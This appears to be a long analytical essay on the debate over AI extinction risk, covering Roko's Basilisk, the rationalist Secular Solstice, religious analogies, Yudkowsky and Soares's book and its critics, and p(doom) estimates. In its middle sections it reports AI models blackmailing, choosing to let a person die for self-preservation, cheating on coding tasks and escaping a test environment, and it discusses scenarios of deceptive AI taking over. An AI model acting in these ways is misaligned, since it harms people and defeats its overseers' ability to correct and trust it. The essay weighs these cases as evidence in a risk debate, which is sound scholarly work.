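The stock example of religion on LessWrong is a thought experiment called Roko's Basilisk. In July 2010 a user named Roko posted an argument about a future superintelligence built to do as much good as possible. The sooner such an AI exists, the more good it can do. So it might adopt a policy of punishing people who had known it was possible and hadn't helped, perhaps by torturing simulated copies of them, because the prospect of punishment would make people build it faster. Someone who has never heard the idea can't respond to the threat, so only those who know about it are in danger. (A basilisk is a mythical animal that harms anyone who looks at it.)

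Roko thought nobody should build an AI that could reason like this, and he was criticising a design that Yudkowsky had proposed, though writers often retell his argument as an appeal to help build the AI or fund the people trying. Other LessWrong users promptly rejected the argument. Once the AI exists, torturing people can't change what they did, so the threat works only if people in the past could predict the AI's decisions and the AI could count on their having done so. LessWrong's wiki entry, *Roko's basilisk*, notes that this would take a lot of shared information and trust, which the two sides don't appear to have.

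Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and banned the subject, writing that the post had done "actual psychological damage" to at least some readers. An encyclopaedia article, also titled *Roko's basilisk*, says the ban lasted five years. Yudkowsky later explained that he had not thought Roko was right, but was shocked that Roko had publicly posted an idea he believed would get its readers tortured. He also worried that some variant of the argument might work. The ban made the post famous. Outsiders took the ban as proof that LessWrong users believed the argument, and users had little chance to correct them because they weren't allowed to discuss the argument on the site.

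Nobody seems to have counted the people who believe in the Basilisk. A few readers were evidently distressed by it, and the encyclopaedia article names one person who took the threat as real, Ziz LaSota, leader of a splinter group called the Zizians. In *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, Epstein nevertheless treats the Basilisk as a community of belief larger or more influential than Way of the Future, a church that the former Google engineer Anthony Levandowski registered with the US tax authorities for the worship of an AI godhead. Levandowski claimed a couple of thousand participants when he relaunched the church in 2023. Epstein gives no evidence that the Basilisk has nearly as many believers.

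Singler makes the more careful claim that expecting an AI to act as a being with its own purposes is "implicit religion", a term for commitments that work like religious ones for people who wouldn't call them religious. The people in this case openly derided religion. In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal argued that it is prudent to believe in God, because an eternity of reward or punishment outweighs whatever a believer gives up. The Basilisk works in much the same way, with a small chance of an enormous punishment. Some forum members noticed the likeness and said they had heard the argument at Sunday school. The usual reply to Pascal also applies to the Basilisk, since for all anyone knows, a different AI might punish the people who did help.

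Singler's account of despair on LessWrong relies heavily on the Basilisk, though, which is poor evidence about fear of AI in general. The Basilisk is also quite unlike the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The AI that Yudkowsky and Soares describe would kill the people who built it along with the people who tried to stop them, without judging anybody.

### The Solstice of December 2025

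A better case is the Secular Solstice, in which hundreds of people take part openly. Raymond Arnold, a web developer and former Catholic who now helps run LessWrong, tried out the holiday on 19 friends in a New York apartment in 2011. Nearly 500 people attended the event at a Berkeley music venue on 6 December 2025, according to Religion News Service's *At Bay Area's Secular Solstice, Rationalists grapple with AI doomsday* (2025). Researchers from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and MIRI were on the guest list.

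The audience began with Monty Python's "Always Look on the Bright Side of Life", accompanied by a live band and a choir of 28. As the songs and speeches grew more sombre, the chandeliers dimmed a notch at a time. Then Arnold sat down on the edge of the stage and told the audience, his voice breaking, "I don't think we're gonna make it." After that the songs became more defiant and the lights gradually came back up. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, read a version of C. S. Lewis's 1948 essay about atomic war, with AI in place of the bomb. It urged people to let the AI find them teaching, singing, playing with children or phoning their elected representative. Yudkowsky stood up in the audience and said, "Going insane because the world is ending is a skill issue." The last song was about people leaving a dying sun.

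A few days earlier, in *Future Proofing Solstice*, Arnold had explained that once his p(doom) passed 50 per cent, he had begun to feel that the ceremony no longer helped in the way he wanted. He could either admit that he didn't know how 500 people should face the question of survival together if the answer was no, or try to do it well. One commenter doubted that there was a healthy way to believe the world was ending, any more than there is a healthy way to be in a car crash. Another answered that people in besieged cities and encircled armies have had to keep working while expecting to die, and that some have coped better than others.

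In *Follow-through on Bay Solstice* (2025), Arnold wrote that he expected fewer than a quarter of the audience to share his pessimism and had not set out to convert the rest. One of the choir's directors, who works in policy at Google, told Religion News Service that she was "not as doomy" as Arnold but found the danger plausible. Arnold warned future organisers against using a ritual with a "somewhat-hypnotic arc" to shape what people believe. He thought a Solstice like this should happen once, not every year, and he offered refunds to anyone who left feeling worse. At least one attendee, whom the 2024 event had left defiant, left this one "angry and sad". In *Little Echo* (2025), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Arnold that the odds were against humanity, but he came away with an old football chant in his head, "I believe that we will win."

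The resemblance to a church service is deliberate but limited to form. Arnold has earnestly called himself a "village priest", but when a practising Christian posted *General thoughts on secular solstice* on LessWrong, a commenter answered that hostility to religion was a feature of the community, "not a bug". Arnold's caution about ritual still seems justified. People singing together in the dark are poorly placed to weigh an argument, and some of these people work at companies whose plans depend on that argument.

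### Does the likeness count against the claim?

Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, thinks talk of AI doom is a form of prophecy. Thelot lays out six stages of a typical story about the end times: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a period of trials, a moment when humanity may perish, a rescue by some higher power, and a utopia. Talk about AI includes all six, with alignment researchers as the rescuers. Thelot infers that the warnings should matter less to policymakers and are more interesting as a sign of ancient anxieties. But one of Thelot's examples of the rescue stage is a team of scientists who work out at the last second how to divert an asteroid. A warning about an asteroid would fit the template too, and that fit would not show whether the asteroid was coming.

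A stronger argument is a reference-class argument, which judges a new claim by how often similar claims have come true. In *The AI messiah*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Briggs (2022) imagined a stranger who announces that God is coming to earth, maybe in 20 years, maybe in 200. The stranger says that if people prepare, they will have heaven on earth and their descendants may spread across the galaxy, but if they don't, everyone will die, or worse. Briggs thought most arguments for large investments in alignment research had this form. People have made many such claims, and all of them so far have been wrong, so he gave the claim about AI a weight very close to zero.

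Even taken at face value, the record of failed apocalyptic predictions doesn't reduce the chance of AI doom to zero. Thelot cites a Wikipedia list of more than 200 dated predictions of the apocalypse. Suppose that 200 of them belong in the same group as AI doom and that all of them failed. Laplace's rule, a standard way of estimating the chance of something that has never happened, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. That puts the chance that the next prediction comes true at 1/202, or about half a per cent. If the event would kill eight billion people, that is an expected 40 million deaths. The record is also weaker evidence than 200 separate tests would be, because many of the predictors were reading the same scriptures.

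Commenters on the post objected to the choice of group. One instead compared warnings about AI to those of a physicist in 1942 who says that atomic weapons are coming, a doctor in January 2020 who wants to lock down a province, and a scout who tells the Aztec court in 1519 that strangers have landed. The commenter said the Aztecs had heard plenty of false alarms from their priests, and the strangers destroyed them anyway. Briggs replied that he meant a narrower group, claims about a godlike being whose arrival brings paradise or ruin depending on what people do first. But AI fits that group partly because Briggs chose to describe it in those words. The critic's examples are skewed the other way, since everyone now knows those alarms were justified. A fair list would also include technological scares that came to nothing.

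Other commenters thought people should simply look at the evidence. One imagined that the stranger could show that prayers to the approaching god already worked, worked better every year, and had earned some people billions. Another imagined the world's most cheerful man saying on a sunny day that the weather is lovely. You doubt him because he always says that, although you could just look up. His bias is a reason to ignore what he says, but it doesn't make rain more likely.

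Someone else in the discussion noticed that many people who worry about AI, when asked why, first say that a lot of smart people are worried. The likeness to a religious movement does matter for them, because they are relying on other people's judgment. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) uses the Solstice as background for deciding how far to trust the people who warn of extinction. That use is reasonable, but it doesn't answer their arguments.

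How far the resemblance to prophecy should lower someone's estimate of the probability of doom depends on how often true warnings also sound apocalyptic. Suppose their initial estimate is 10 per cent and false warnings always sound apocalyptic. If 90 per cent of true warnings do too, hearing apocalyptic language should lower the estimate only to about 9 per cent. If half of them do, it should fall to about 5 per cent. Lagerkvist and colleagues hold that people raised in a culture full of biblical images use them in troubled times without noticing. If so, people will describe real dangers in those images too, which makes the smaller correction more accurate and means that this theory of prophetic memory gives little support to anyone who wants to dismiss the warnings.

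*The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, a student's essay also published on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers a further reply. Nobody can look back on a history in which humanity died out, so everyone able to check has seen every prediction of extinction fail, and would have seen the same thing whether such predictions were mostly foolish or mostly sound. This is correct, but it defends fewer predictions than one might think. Most of those on Thelot's list come from Judaism, Christianity and Islam, and many predictions from these religions concern events that people would have lived to see, such as the coming of a messiah. The failure of those predictions counts in full. People who expect extinction also usually expect other things to happen first, and survivors can check those too.

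The student still sides with the sceptics, because climate scientists have a better track record than AI researchers. Seventeen climate models published between 1970 and 2000 all correctly projected warming, and ten were consistent with the rate scientists later observed. AI researchers, by contrast, have a history of broken promises. James Lighthill's 1973 report on British AI research found pronounced disappointment among the people doing it, and Japan's Fifth Generation project spent $850 million before its disappointing end in 1992. The student concludes that climate scientists have earned people's trust and that AI researchers who predict an apocalypse are closer to evangelical preachers.

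Comparing track records is at least the right sort of test, because it measures how well a method has worked rather than how the story sounds. But the evidence is dated, since the past failures were failures to build capable machines, and machines have since become far more capable. Those failures also gave no evidence of what a very capable machine would do. And the climate models' record comes from projecting temperatures, which is a more modest task than predicting the end of civilisation.

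Warnings about nuclear war were much like warnings about AI. A few physicists understood the danger before anyone else did, the end might be near, and humanity had to change its ways to avoid it. In *Eternal Winter, Endless Light*, a speech for an earlier Solstice, Arnold described North Korean warheads of more than 100 kilotons and missiles that could reach the American west coast. Seismologists had detected the tests, and the candles and songs had no bearing on whether their findings were right. Nuclear war has not killed everyone, so the example doesn't vindicate any prediction of extinction, but it does show that a warning can sound like prophecy and still be about a real danger.

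Briggs later softened his position. He still considered messianic claims about AI very likely wrong, but he wrote that this was no reason for complacency. People from cultures with a strong Jewish or Christian inheritance might just be using a familiar story to express their hopes and fears. One of his critics had suggested a more useful way to apply the comparison, which is to distrust the parts that make the story a good one. A single godlike AI that suddenly appears and settles everyone's fate is easier to imagine and retell than thousands of systems gradually taking over the economy, so people may find the sudden version more probable than they should, even if the danger is real.

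### What the comparison does explain

The religious comparison is much better at explaining how people behave. People can't learn what to do from a probability alone, but a prophet tells them what they are doing wrong and gives them a part in preventing the disaster. At Singler's conference, one speaker urged an audience of young academics to do more about suffering than write journal articles. Mowshowitz describes a happy life of friends, family and football that he mostly sets aside to follow AI news, because he knows that nothing else would satisfy him if he ignored it.

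The comparison with religion also helps to explain how the neighbouring effective altruists recruit and keep members. Many of them pledge to give away at least a tenth of their income for the rest of their working lives, which Singler calls a form of secular tithing. One guide suggested that members who were shy about raising the subject could give their friends copies of a book by the philosopher Peter Singer. Briggs also points to their special diets, large gatherings and small groups that discuss key texts. He meant the comparison partly as praise, since few other institutions have shaped behaviour as consistently or for as long as religions have. A commenter fairly objected that environmentalists and political parties hold meetings too. Any movement that asks a great deal of its members may develop habits like these, whether or not it predicts the end of the world.

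Ritual gives people something to do with a belief that they can't act on all the time. Arnold hoped that people who grieved in advance, together for one evening, would be less gripped by fear afterwards. Someone who chose not to attend told him that it seemed unhealthy for the community's biggest holiday to dwell on pessimism, and that speakers could gain status by being sad in public and making the audience cry. Arnold agreed that this was a real concern.

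## How is certainty expressed, by those who warn and by those who dismiss?

Arnold told the Solstice audience, as a personal opinion, that he didn't think humanity would make it, and he expected most of them to disagree. Yudkowsky has often written about the same outcome as if it were certain. In his 2022 essay "Death with Dignity" he suggested that people aim to die with slightly more dignity, since humanity was not going to solve alignment. He measured dignity by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival, so any work that doubles the odds counts equally. Raising the chance of survival from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 counts for about as much as raising it from 1 in 3 to 1 in 2. This gives people a reason to keep working when they expect to fail. It also makes the despair hard to argue with, because any useful work a reader points to counts only as a way to earn more dignity.

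### A warning for the general reader

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky wrote with Soares, came out three years later for a much wider public. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who read a draft, wrote in a blog post of the same title that the pair wanted preorders to help it onto the bestseller lists. The book is also less resigned than the essay. According to S.K., a LessWrong user who has summarised and defended it, the last chapters call for countries to work together to stop anyone building superintelligence before somebody solves alignment.

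Yudkowsky and Soares rely heavily on stories. The chapter with their main argument for expecting misaligned AI includes roughly 800 words of dialogue between two aliens watching the Earth and more than 1,400 about an imaginary company, Galvanic, and its AI, Mink, according to *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). Three later chapters follow another fictional AI, Sable, as it defeats humanity. Parables suit a popular book because they can quickly convey an idea to readers who know nothing about machine learning. But the writer decides how a parable ends, so it can explain a claim without providing evidence for it.

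Yudkowsky and Soares's most important comparison is between AI training and evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever helped animals to reproduce, yet people came to love ice cream and peacocks grew enormous tails. An observer who knew only what selection rewarded would have struggled to predict either. Yudkowsky and Soares think the motives that training produces in an AI will be just as hard to predict.

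Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty also depends on the claim that the outcome is easier to predict than the path to it. A beginner who plays chess against a grandmaster can't say which move will be decisive but can be almost sure of losing. The analogy supports the claim that people would lose a fight with a superintelligence, but not that there would be a fight. A grandmaster's aim is known because the rules of chess define winning. For the AI's aims, Yudkowsky and Soares have to rely on the comparison with evolution and on the argument that most goals are easier to reach with people out of the way.

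The strength of the claim also varies. The title covers anyone who builds superintelligence by any method. Barnett and colleagues summarise the thesis as a claim about systems that developers train roughly as they do now. Elsewhere Yudkowsky and Soares call a mature AI's preferences "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". Yet Yudkowsky still thinks aligning a superintelligence is possible in principle. The version about present methods is the easiest to defend, but people who see only the cover will remember the title's broader claim.

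### Argument or worldview?

Sigal Samuel, a journalist at Vox, responded to the book in *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling a worldview*. She reports that Yudkowsky has put the odds of extinction at 99.5 per cent and that Soares told her "above 95 percent". Soares objected even to the word "risk". He said that people in a car speeding towards a cliff don't discuss "gravity risk" but yell at the driver to stop. The comparison assumes that everyone in the car can see the cliff, but the two sides disagree about whether it is visible.

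Samuel found many of the book's arguments "alarmingly compelling". Then she would read people she calls "normalists", who expect AI to be a big but manageable technology like electricity, and find them compelling too. She trained in philosophy and can usually say which of two arguments is stronger, but here she could hardly keep both in view, which she compares to seeing the drawing that looks like either a duck or a rabbit. She concluded that each was a worldview, a package of assumptions, values and ways of reading evidence, in which a faulty part can go unnoticed because the whole seems plausible. The headline is harsher on the "doomers" because it applies this point only to them.

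Samuel's diagnosis helps explain why the two camps learn so little from the same news. When a chatbot flatters a user into a delusion, one camp sees an early symptom of uncontrollable AI and the other sees a product defect. But a worldview still contains arguments, and Samuel recommends examining its parts separately. Yudkowsky, for example, wants superintelligence eventually, so that people can settle another solar system before the sun dies. Many readers won't share that ambition, but they can ignore it and still object to being killed by AI.

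### What would count against the theory?

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu have an interest in the outcome, because they founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI. They begin by noting that critics say their work will destroy the world. They complain that no behaviour by present-day AI seems able to count against Yudkowsky and Soares's theory. They ask for a theory that predicts something about the weaker systems that come first, and they agree that it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as proof.

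The nearest thing to evidence that Barnett and colleagues found in Yudkowsky and Soares's book was a list of six kinds of incident in its online appendix. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had blackmailed and schemed in tests. Several models had chosen to let a person die in a hypothetical scenario to preserve themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", ChatGPT became extremely sycophantic after an update, and chatbots had driven some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that these cases look just as you would expect if AIs have "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues answered that blackmail, cheating, flattery and antisemitism are all thoroughly human.

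S.K. replied that some of the behaviour really is strange. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, developed a persona obsessed with spirals and got users to post messages about it on Reddit, which no one has explained well. But S.K. also pointed out that human drives in an AI would be little comfort, since humans have committed genocide. A reader of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum likewise called the question of whether AI is alien a red herring, because any one person who became superintelligent would be dangerous too. How far an AI's motives resemble ours does seem to matter less than whether people could still correct it if they disliked what it did.

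Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Millions of people use chatbots every day and hardly ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares regard friendliness as weak evidence, because companies train chatbots until they sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that a coworker who brings in home-made cookies might also be plotting to poison the office, but it would be silly to believe this without some specific sign. S.K. answers that no existing model could take over or survive without people, so a model with bad intentions would gain nothing by acting on them yet.

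Yudkowsky and Soares can consistently treat a model's bad behaviour as strong evidence and its good behaviour as weak evidence, but they can't treat good behaviour as no evidence at all. Suppose a test of a current model has a 10 per cent chance of turning up something sinister if the alarming theory is true, and a 1 per cent chance if the reassuring theory is true. Someone who starts out undecided between the two should put the alarming theory at 91 per cent after a sinister result, but only lower it to 48 per cent after a clean one. Ten independent clean results in a row would bring it down to 28 per cent. Yudkowsky himself taught LessWrong in the Sequences that if seeing something would raise your confidence, not seeing it has to lower it.

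The record of AI behaviour includes some bad results, and the two sides read them differently. Two OpenAI models reportedly escaped from a sealed-off testing environment (Fortune, 2026). Yudkowsky and Soares could treat this as a sign of worse to come. Barnett and colleagues could answer that they had already named reward hacking, in which an AI finds an unintended way to score well, among the most plausible future dangers. Both theories can explain the escape afterwards, so it would tell us much more if each side had written down beforehand how likely it was. Barnett and colleagues say that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models or how easily developers would get such capable systems to behave well, and that the pair have repeatedly explained afterwards that their theory allowed for it.

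One defender on the Effective Altruism Forum rejected the demand for data altogether, arguing that some dangers won't appear until systems are very capable, so people have to reason about them in advance. The defender called it "silly" to answer a logical argument with "there's no empirical evidence". The defender has a point about new dangers, because people who accepted only risks with a direct precedent would always miss the first disaster of a new kind. But logic alone can't show that an argument's premises are true, and several of the premises here are factual claims about what training does to a network.

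### Evolution, dragons and Microsoft

Barnett and colleagues also think the comparison with evolution fails. Natural selection could influence behaviour only through the genome, which holds far less information than a brain and nothing that an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the usual method of training a neural network, adjusts all the network's internal numbers directly, which makes it more like a child's learning than like evolution. A child who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too. S.K. objected that communities have also condemned extramarital sex without stopping it.

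Both examples are fair, and they suggest that upbringing is better at shaping which rules people accept than how they behave when breaking one would benefit them. An AI with a real chance to seize power would face a temptation it had never encountered in training. Finer control over the network helps developers get the behaviour they can observe and score, which is a real advantage over evolution, but it helps much less with behaviour in situations they can't stage.

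Yudkowsky and Soares claim that humanity gets "one try". They divide history into a time before an AI could kill everyone and a time after, and say that engineers can test ideas only in the first but need them to work in the second. Barnett and colleagues doubt that the line is sharp. They say Microsoft is already too powerful for anyone to just switch off but nowhere near able to take over the world. They expect AIs to pass through a similar middle stage, in which people can find and correct faults, much as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Yudkowsky and Soares had already replied to the similar point that AI might improve slowly. They imagined people trying to enslave a brood of young dragons, which would one day "look at each other and nod and then roast you" however slowly they grew up.

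Barnett and colleagues object that nobody has any data on dragons. Microsoft isn't a close match either, since it is made up of people who can quit, leak documents or go to prison. A long middle period would certainly help, but how much depends on whether dangerous systems fail visibly during it. A system that behaves well only because it can't yet win would not fail visibly.

People could check a good deal of the thesis before superintelligence exists. They can see whether training produces motives nobody asked for, and whether a fix for one generation of models still works in the next. (Samuel notes that chatbots went on flattering users in dangerous ways after companies had tried to make them less sycophantic.) They can also compare how models behave when they do and don't detect a test, and watch whether abilities grow steadily or in jumps. But nobody can safely test whether a system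 that could take over would do so. Bad results on everything else would justify great alarm, but it's difficult to see how they could support an estimate of 99.5 per cent while that question stayed open, and good results couldn't bring the estimate to zero.

One LessWrong reader argued that Yudkowsky and Soares would probably hold the same view even if none of the six incidents had happened. If so, the incidents illustrate their view, which rests on other grounds. The charge of unfalsifiability is therefore too strong for the thesis as a whole, but largely fair as a criticism of how they use current evidence.

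### "This is all happening anyway"

Barnett and colleagues end by criticising the conclusion that AI "will inevitably kill all humans with very high probability". But the warning in Yudkowsky and Soares's book is conditional on someone building superintelligence, and they want governments to make sure that nobody does. The separate claim that superintelligence can't be stopped comes more often from people who favour building AI.

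In Marginal Revolution's *Thursday assorted links* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen complained that Scott Alexander had ignored "my critical point that this is all happening anyway" and the "all-critical China argument", which is usually that if America holds back, China won't. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu have argued in another essay that full automation is coming whoever builds it, so the only real choice is whether to hurry it along. One critic on LessWrong thought this was a convenient way to free themselves from moral obligations. The claim that a technology is inevitable is also at least as hard to refute as anything in the book, because those who make it can describe any pause, however long, as a delay. Anthropic uses a milder version to justify building something it fears. It argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers who care about safety had better be among the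 leaders.

A person can believe that superintelligence would be deadly, that it is unstoppable, both, or neither. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would be deadly but could be stopped. Cowen thought AI was coming and that the case for going ahead was strong. Someone who thinks superintelligence is both deadly and unstoppable has no reason to campaign against it, so campaigners usually deny that it is unstoppable.

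Believing that an AI race is inevitable can also help cause one. Suppose two AI developers each score 3 if both stop, 2 if they race alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if they stop while the other races. Let *q* be the probability that one developer assigns to the other racing. Its expected score is 3(1 − *q*) if it stops and 2(1 − *q*) + *q* if it races, so stopping is better whenever *q* is below a half. Developers who trust each other to stop will therefore both stop, but if they are convinced that a race is inevitable, they will both race, even though each would prefer that both stopped.

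The result changes if winning alone is worth more than a joint halt, say 4 instead of 2. Racing is then the better choice whatever the other side does, and only an agreement with inspections and penalties could prevent it. So the disagreement about whether AI can be stopped is partly about how good it would be to win. Anyone who accepts that superintelligence kills its builders will expect very little benefit from building it first. This is why Yudkowsky and Soares can be so gloomy about the technology and still think a treaty is worth pursuing. Once leaders are persuaded of the danger, self-interest should give them much of the reason to halt.

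Some evidence suggests that the industry now treats the pace of AI development as a choice. Fortune reports that in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" it. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 and added that Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the letter, which made him noticeably more hopeful. But the request doesn't show that the tools would work, and someone can want to slow down while still expecting superintelligence to arrive a few years later.

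### "Preposterous"

Sceptics can be just as sure of themselves. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, told the broadcaster Anderson Cooper that humanity might not be here in five years. In response, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told readers they needn't worry about it. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, dismissed such scenarios as "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" that distract from harm AI is already doing. He also defended Coxon against false stories about his career and an unsupported claim that he was a Democratic operative. Marcus attached a date, 2030, to the scenario he was rejecting, which makes his prediction testable.

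Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, rejects much more than one date. In a statement that Cowen published as Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), Pinker called the discussion "unmoored" from evolutionary biology, psychology, real AI and the history of technology. He accused participants of "a bad epistemic habit" of piling one dubious assumption on another. Long chains of reasoning deserve suspicion, but how much depends on how likely each step is. An argument that needs ten independent steps has about an 11 per cent chance of holding if each step is 80 per cent likely, and about a one in a thousand chance if each is 50 per cent likely. Someone who calls the conclusion preposterous needs to say which steps are weak.

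On 20 September 2026 Scott Alexander, annoyed by some of Pinker's social media posts, challenged him on X to a public debate with money at stake. He wrote that Pinker had done "enough calling us paranoid and preposterous". Alexander said Pinker's main contribution to public discussion had been to say, or help others say, that people fear AI only because they are male, that their unconventional lifestyles make them untrustworthy and that everyone should laugh them out of the room.

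Six days later, Pinker (2026) declined the challenge in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, comparing it to a duel in which he would fire his pistol into the ground. He argued that formal debates reward put-downs and reduce a complex question to two sides, and that bets should be on verifiable predictions, not an audience vote. He praised Alexander's brilliance and integrity, apologised for any offence and said he had never called him names. He stood by calling most of the scenarios "preposterous", starting with the thought experiment in which an AI turns people's bodies into paperclips, but said that attacking an idea isn't attacking a person.

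That distinction is sound, but it doesn't fully answer the complaint. Alexander had also accused Pinker of spreading other people's insults, and Pinker's denial that he ever insulted Alexander doesn't address that. Pinker's 2023 statement was also about a community's habits of thought, not only its ideas.

In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) agreed that debates are a poor way to find the truth, and joked that he had proposed one because duelling is illegal in California. He called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" and said it would be satisfying to read Pinker's words back to him on stage, ask "Really? Really?" after each sentence, and watch him "squirm".

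Alexander then answered Pinker's objection that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a single quantity that can grow until it becomes omniscience. Pinker had argued that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting. Alexander replied that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that they will at some point pass humans. He said his argument needed nothing "more complicated or philosophically dubious than this". He cited studies that found a general factor of ability across animal species, and noted that the AI models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets. He also went through Pinker's earlier predictions about AI and called him "stubborn".

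Alexander makes the stronger case in this exchange on whether AI will keep improving. He admits that progress must level off somewhere but says there is no good argument for any particular ceiling. That leaves open a ceiling below human level, but this would be quite a coincidence when AI is already solving famous problems in mathematics. His reply doesn't show that a more intelligent system would want to harm anyone, or that it could avoid the need for experiments, which was the second half of Pinker's point.

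Pinker's reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), has "Really? Really?" as its first heading. It opens with a passage from *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander co-wrote, in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. Pinker follows this with lines from a comic song about nuclear war that Tom Lehrer sang in 1959. The mockery is effective, but Lehrer was joking about a real danger. The *AI 2027* passage also comes from only one of the scenario's two endings. In the other, the developers slow down and keep control.

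Four days later Pinker continued his case on the podcast episode *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (Shermer, 2026). The same day, Robbins (2026) imagined Ayn Rand judging the contest in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* and awarding it to Pinker by two and a half points to one. Robbins's Rand complains that the two men agree AI is dangerous and needs regulation, and that the public sees "a frightened man and a calm man" without learning what they are arguing about. She also approves of Pinker's gibe that numerical estimates of extinction are "moods with decimal points".

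Both camps also question each other's honesty. Philip Ball's article in Prospect, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, presents extinction as a story that the AI industry has imposed. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), Alexander listed the usual versions of this suspicion, which are that companies talk about extinction to advertise how powerful their products are, to distract from present harms, or to get regulations that shut out competitors. He called all of them "clearly false", arguing that AI experts outside the companies are just as worried and that many company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. This is good evidence that many of these leaders are sincere, but it can't rule out that they also notice when a warning is good for business, so "clearly" is too strong.

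A sceptic can be less certain than this. Dan Williams, who counts Pinker among the "responsible" sceptics, doubts that AI will soon improve itself rapidly and transform the world within a few years. But in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) says he knows of no knockdown argument against it, so sceptics must allow that the other side may be right. He thinks the best objections concern how fast and how far AI will go, not the direction. He also thinks even that much uncertainty should weigh heavily on what societies decide to do. His position is less quotable than Pinker's or Soares's, and it means preparing for something he doesn't expect.

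## What does a "probability of doom" measure?

People whose views fall between Pinker's and Soares's often state them as a percentage. Mostly insiders did this until September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, responding to a colleague's resignation, put the chance of AI killing all humans at more than 10 per cent "within the next decade". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic as millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely debate and calculate the odds of extinction. "Calculate" overstates the rigour, because there is no agreed way to arrive at a p(doom). Two people who give the same figure may also be answering different questions.

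### Who is answering what

The review *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from eleven well-known people, ranging from below 0.01 per cent to 99.9 per cent. The journalist Amanda Shendruk (2026) prints a shorter list in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, where Sam Altman's entry is ">0%". Neither list gives a deadline or condition for any figure. The economist Tim Harford (2026) quotes Hubinger's estimate in *The problem with P(doom)* and includes its time limit, which most such figures lack. In the table below, "none" means that whoever reported the figure gave no limit or condition, though the speaker may have had one in mind.

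| Person | Figure | Event | Time limit | Condition | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | above 95% | "doom", undefined | none | none | *The AI Risk Spectrum*; Shendruk |
| Nate Soares | above 95% | extinction | none | none, but his book's warning assumes that someone builds superintelligence | Sigal Samuel of Vox |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI | about 80% | AI kills everyone | none | none | Alexander |
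| Scott Alexander | 20% to 33% | extinction by AI | none | none | Pinker |
| Paul Christiano, alignment researcher | 50% | "doom" | "shortly after" the condition is met | human-level AI exists | Alexander |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% to 20%, or 10% to 50% | AI destroys humanity | none | none | *The AI Risk Spectrum*; Alexander |
| Evan Hubinger | above 10% | AI kills all humans | ten years | none | Harford |
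| Ben Garfinkel | low to middle single digits | existential catastrophe from misaligned AI | this century | none | Garfinkel |
| Yann LeCun, AI pioneer and company head | below 0.01% | "doom", undefined | none | none | *The AI Risk Spectrum* |
| Gary Marcus | no number; readers needn't worry | AI kills all humans | 2030 | none | Marcus |
| Steven Pinker | no number; "preposterous" | most doom scenarios | none | none | Pinker |

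Among those who gave a number, only Hubinger and Garfinkel set a time limit in years, and Garfinkel's is several times longer. Christiano's estimate applies only once human-level AI exists. *The AI Risk Spectrum* also gives an unconditional figure of 46 per cent for him.

Multiplying a conditional figure by the chance that the condition comes true gives an unconditional one. Someone who thinks superintelligence is 90 per cent likely within ten years, and would have an 11 per cent chance of killing everyone, has a p(doom) of about 10 per cent. So does someone who thinks it is only 11 per cent likely in that time but would have a 90 per cent chance of killing everyone. But the person who expects superintelligence soon has good reason to work on making it safer, while the person who thinks it deadly would much rather nobody built it.

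Retellings can also change the dates attached to a prediction. Shendruk quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" and a few lines later describes it as a greater than 10 per cent chance "by 2030". Putting the same risk into about four years instead of ten more than doubles the risk per year. Pinker notes that Alexander has given no dates, then supplies 2027 from the scenario Alexander co-wrote. In the passage Pinker quotes from that scenario, however, the AI kills people in mid-2030.

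### Scoring a belief

P(doom) is a degree of belief, which is how confident a person is about something that will happen once or never. A weather forecaster, by contrast, makes a forecast every day, so anyone can check her calibration against how often it rained. Airlines and insurers also use observed frequencies.

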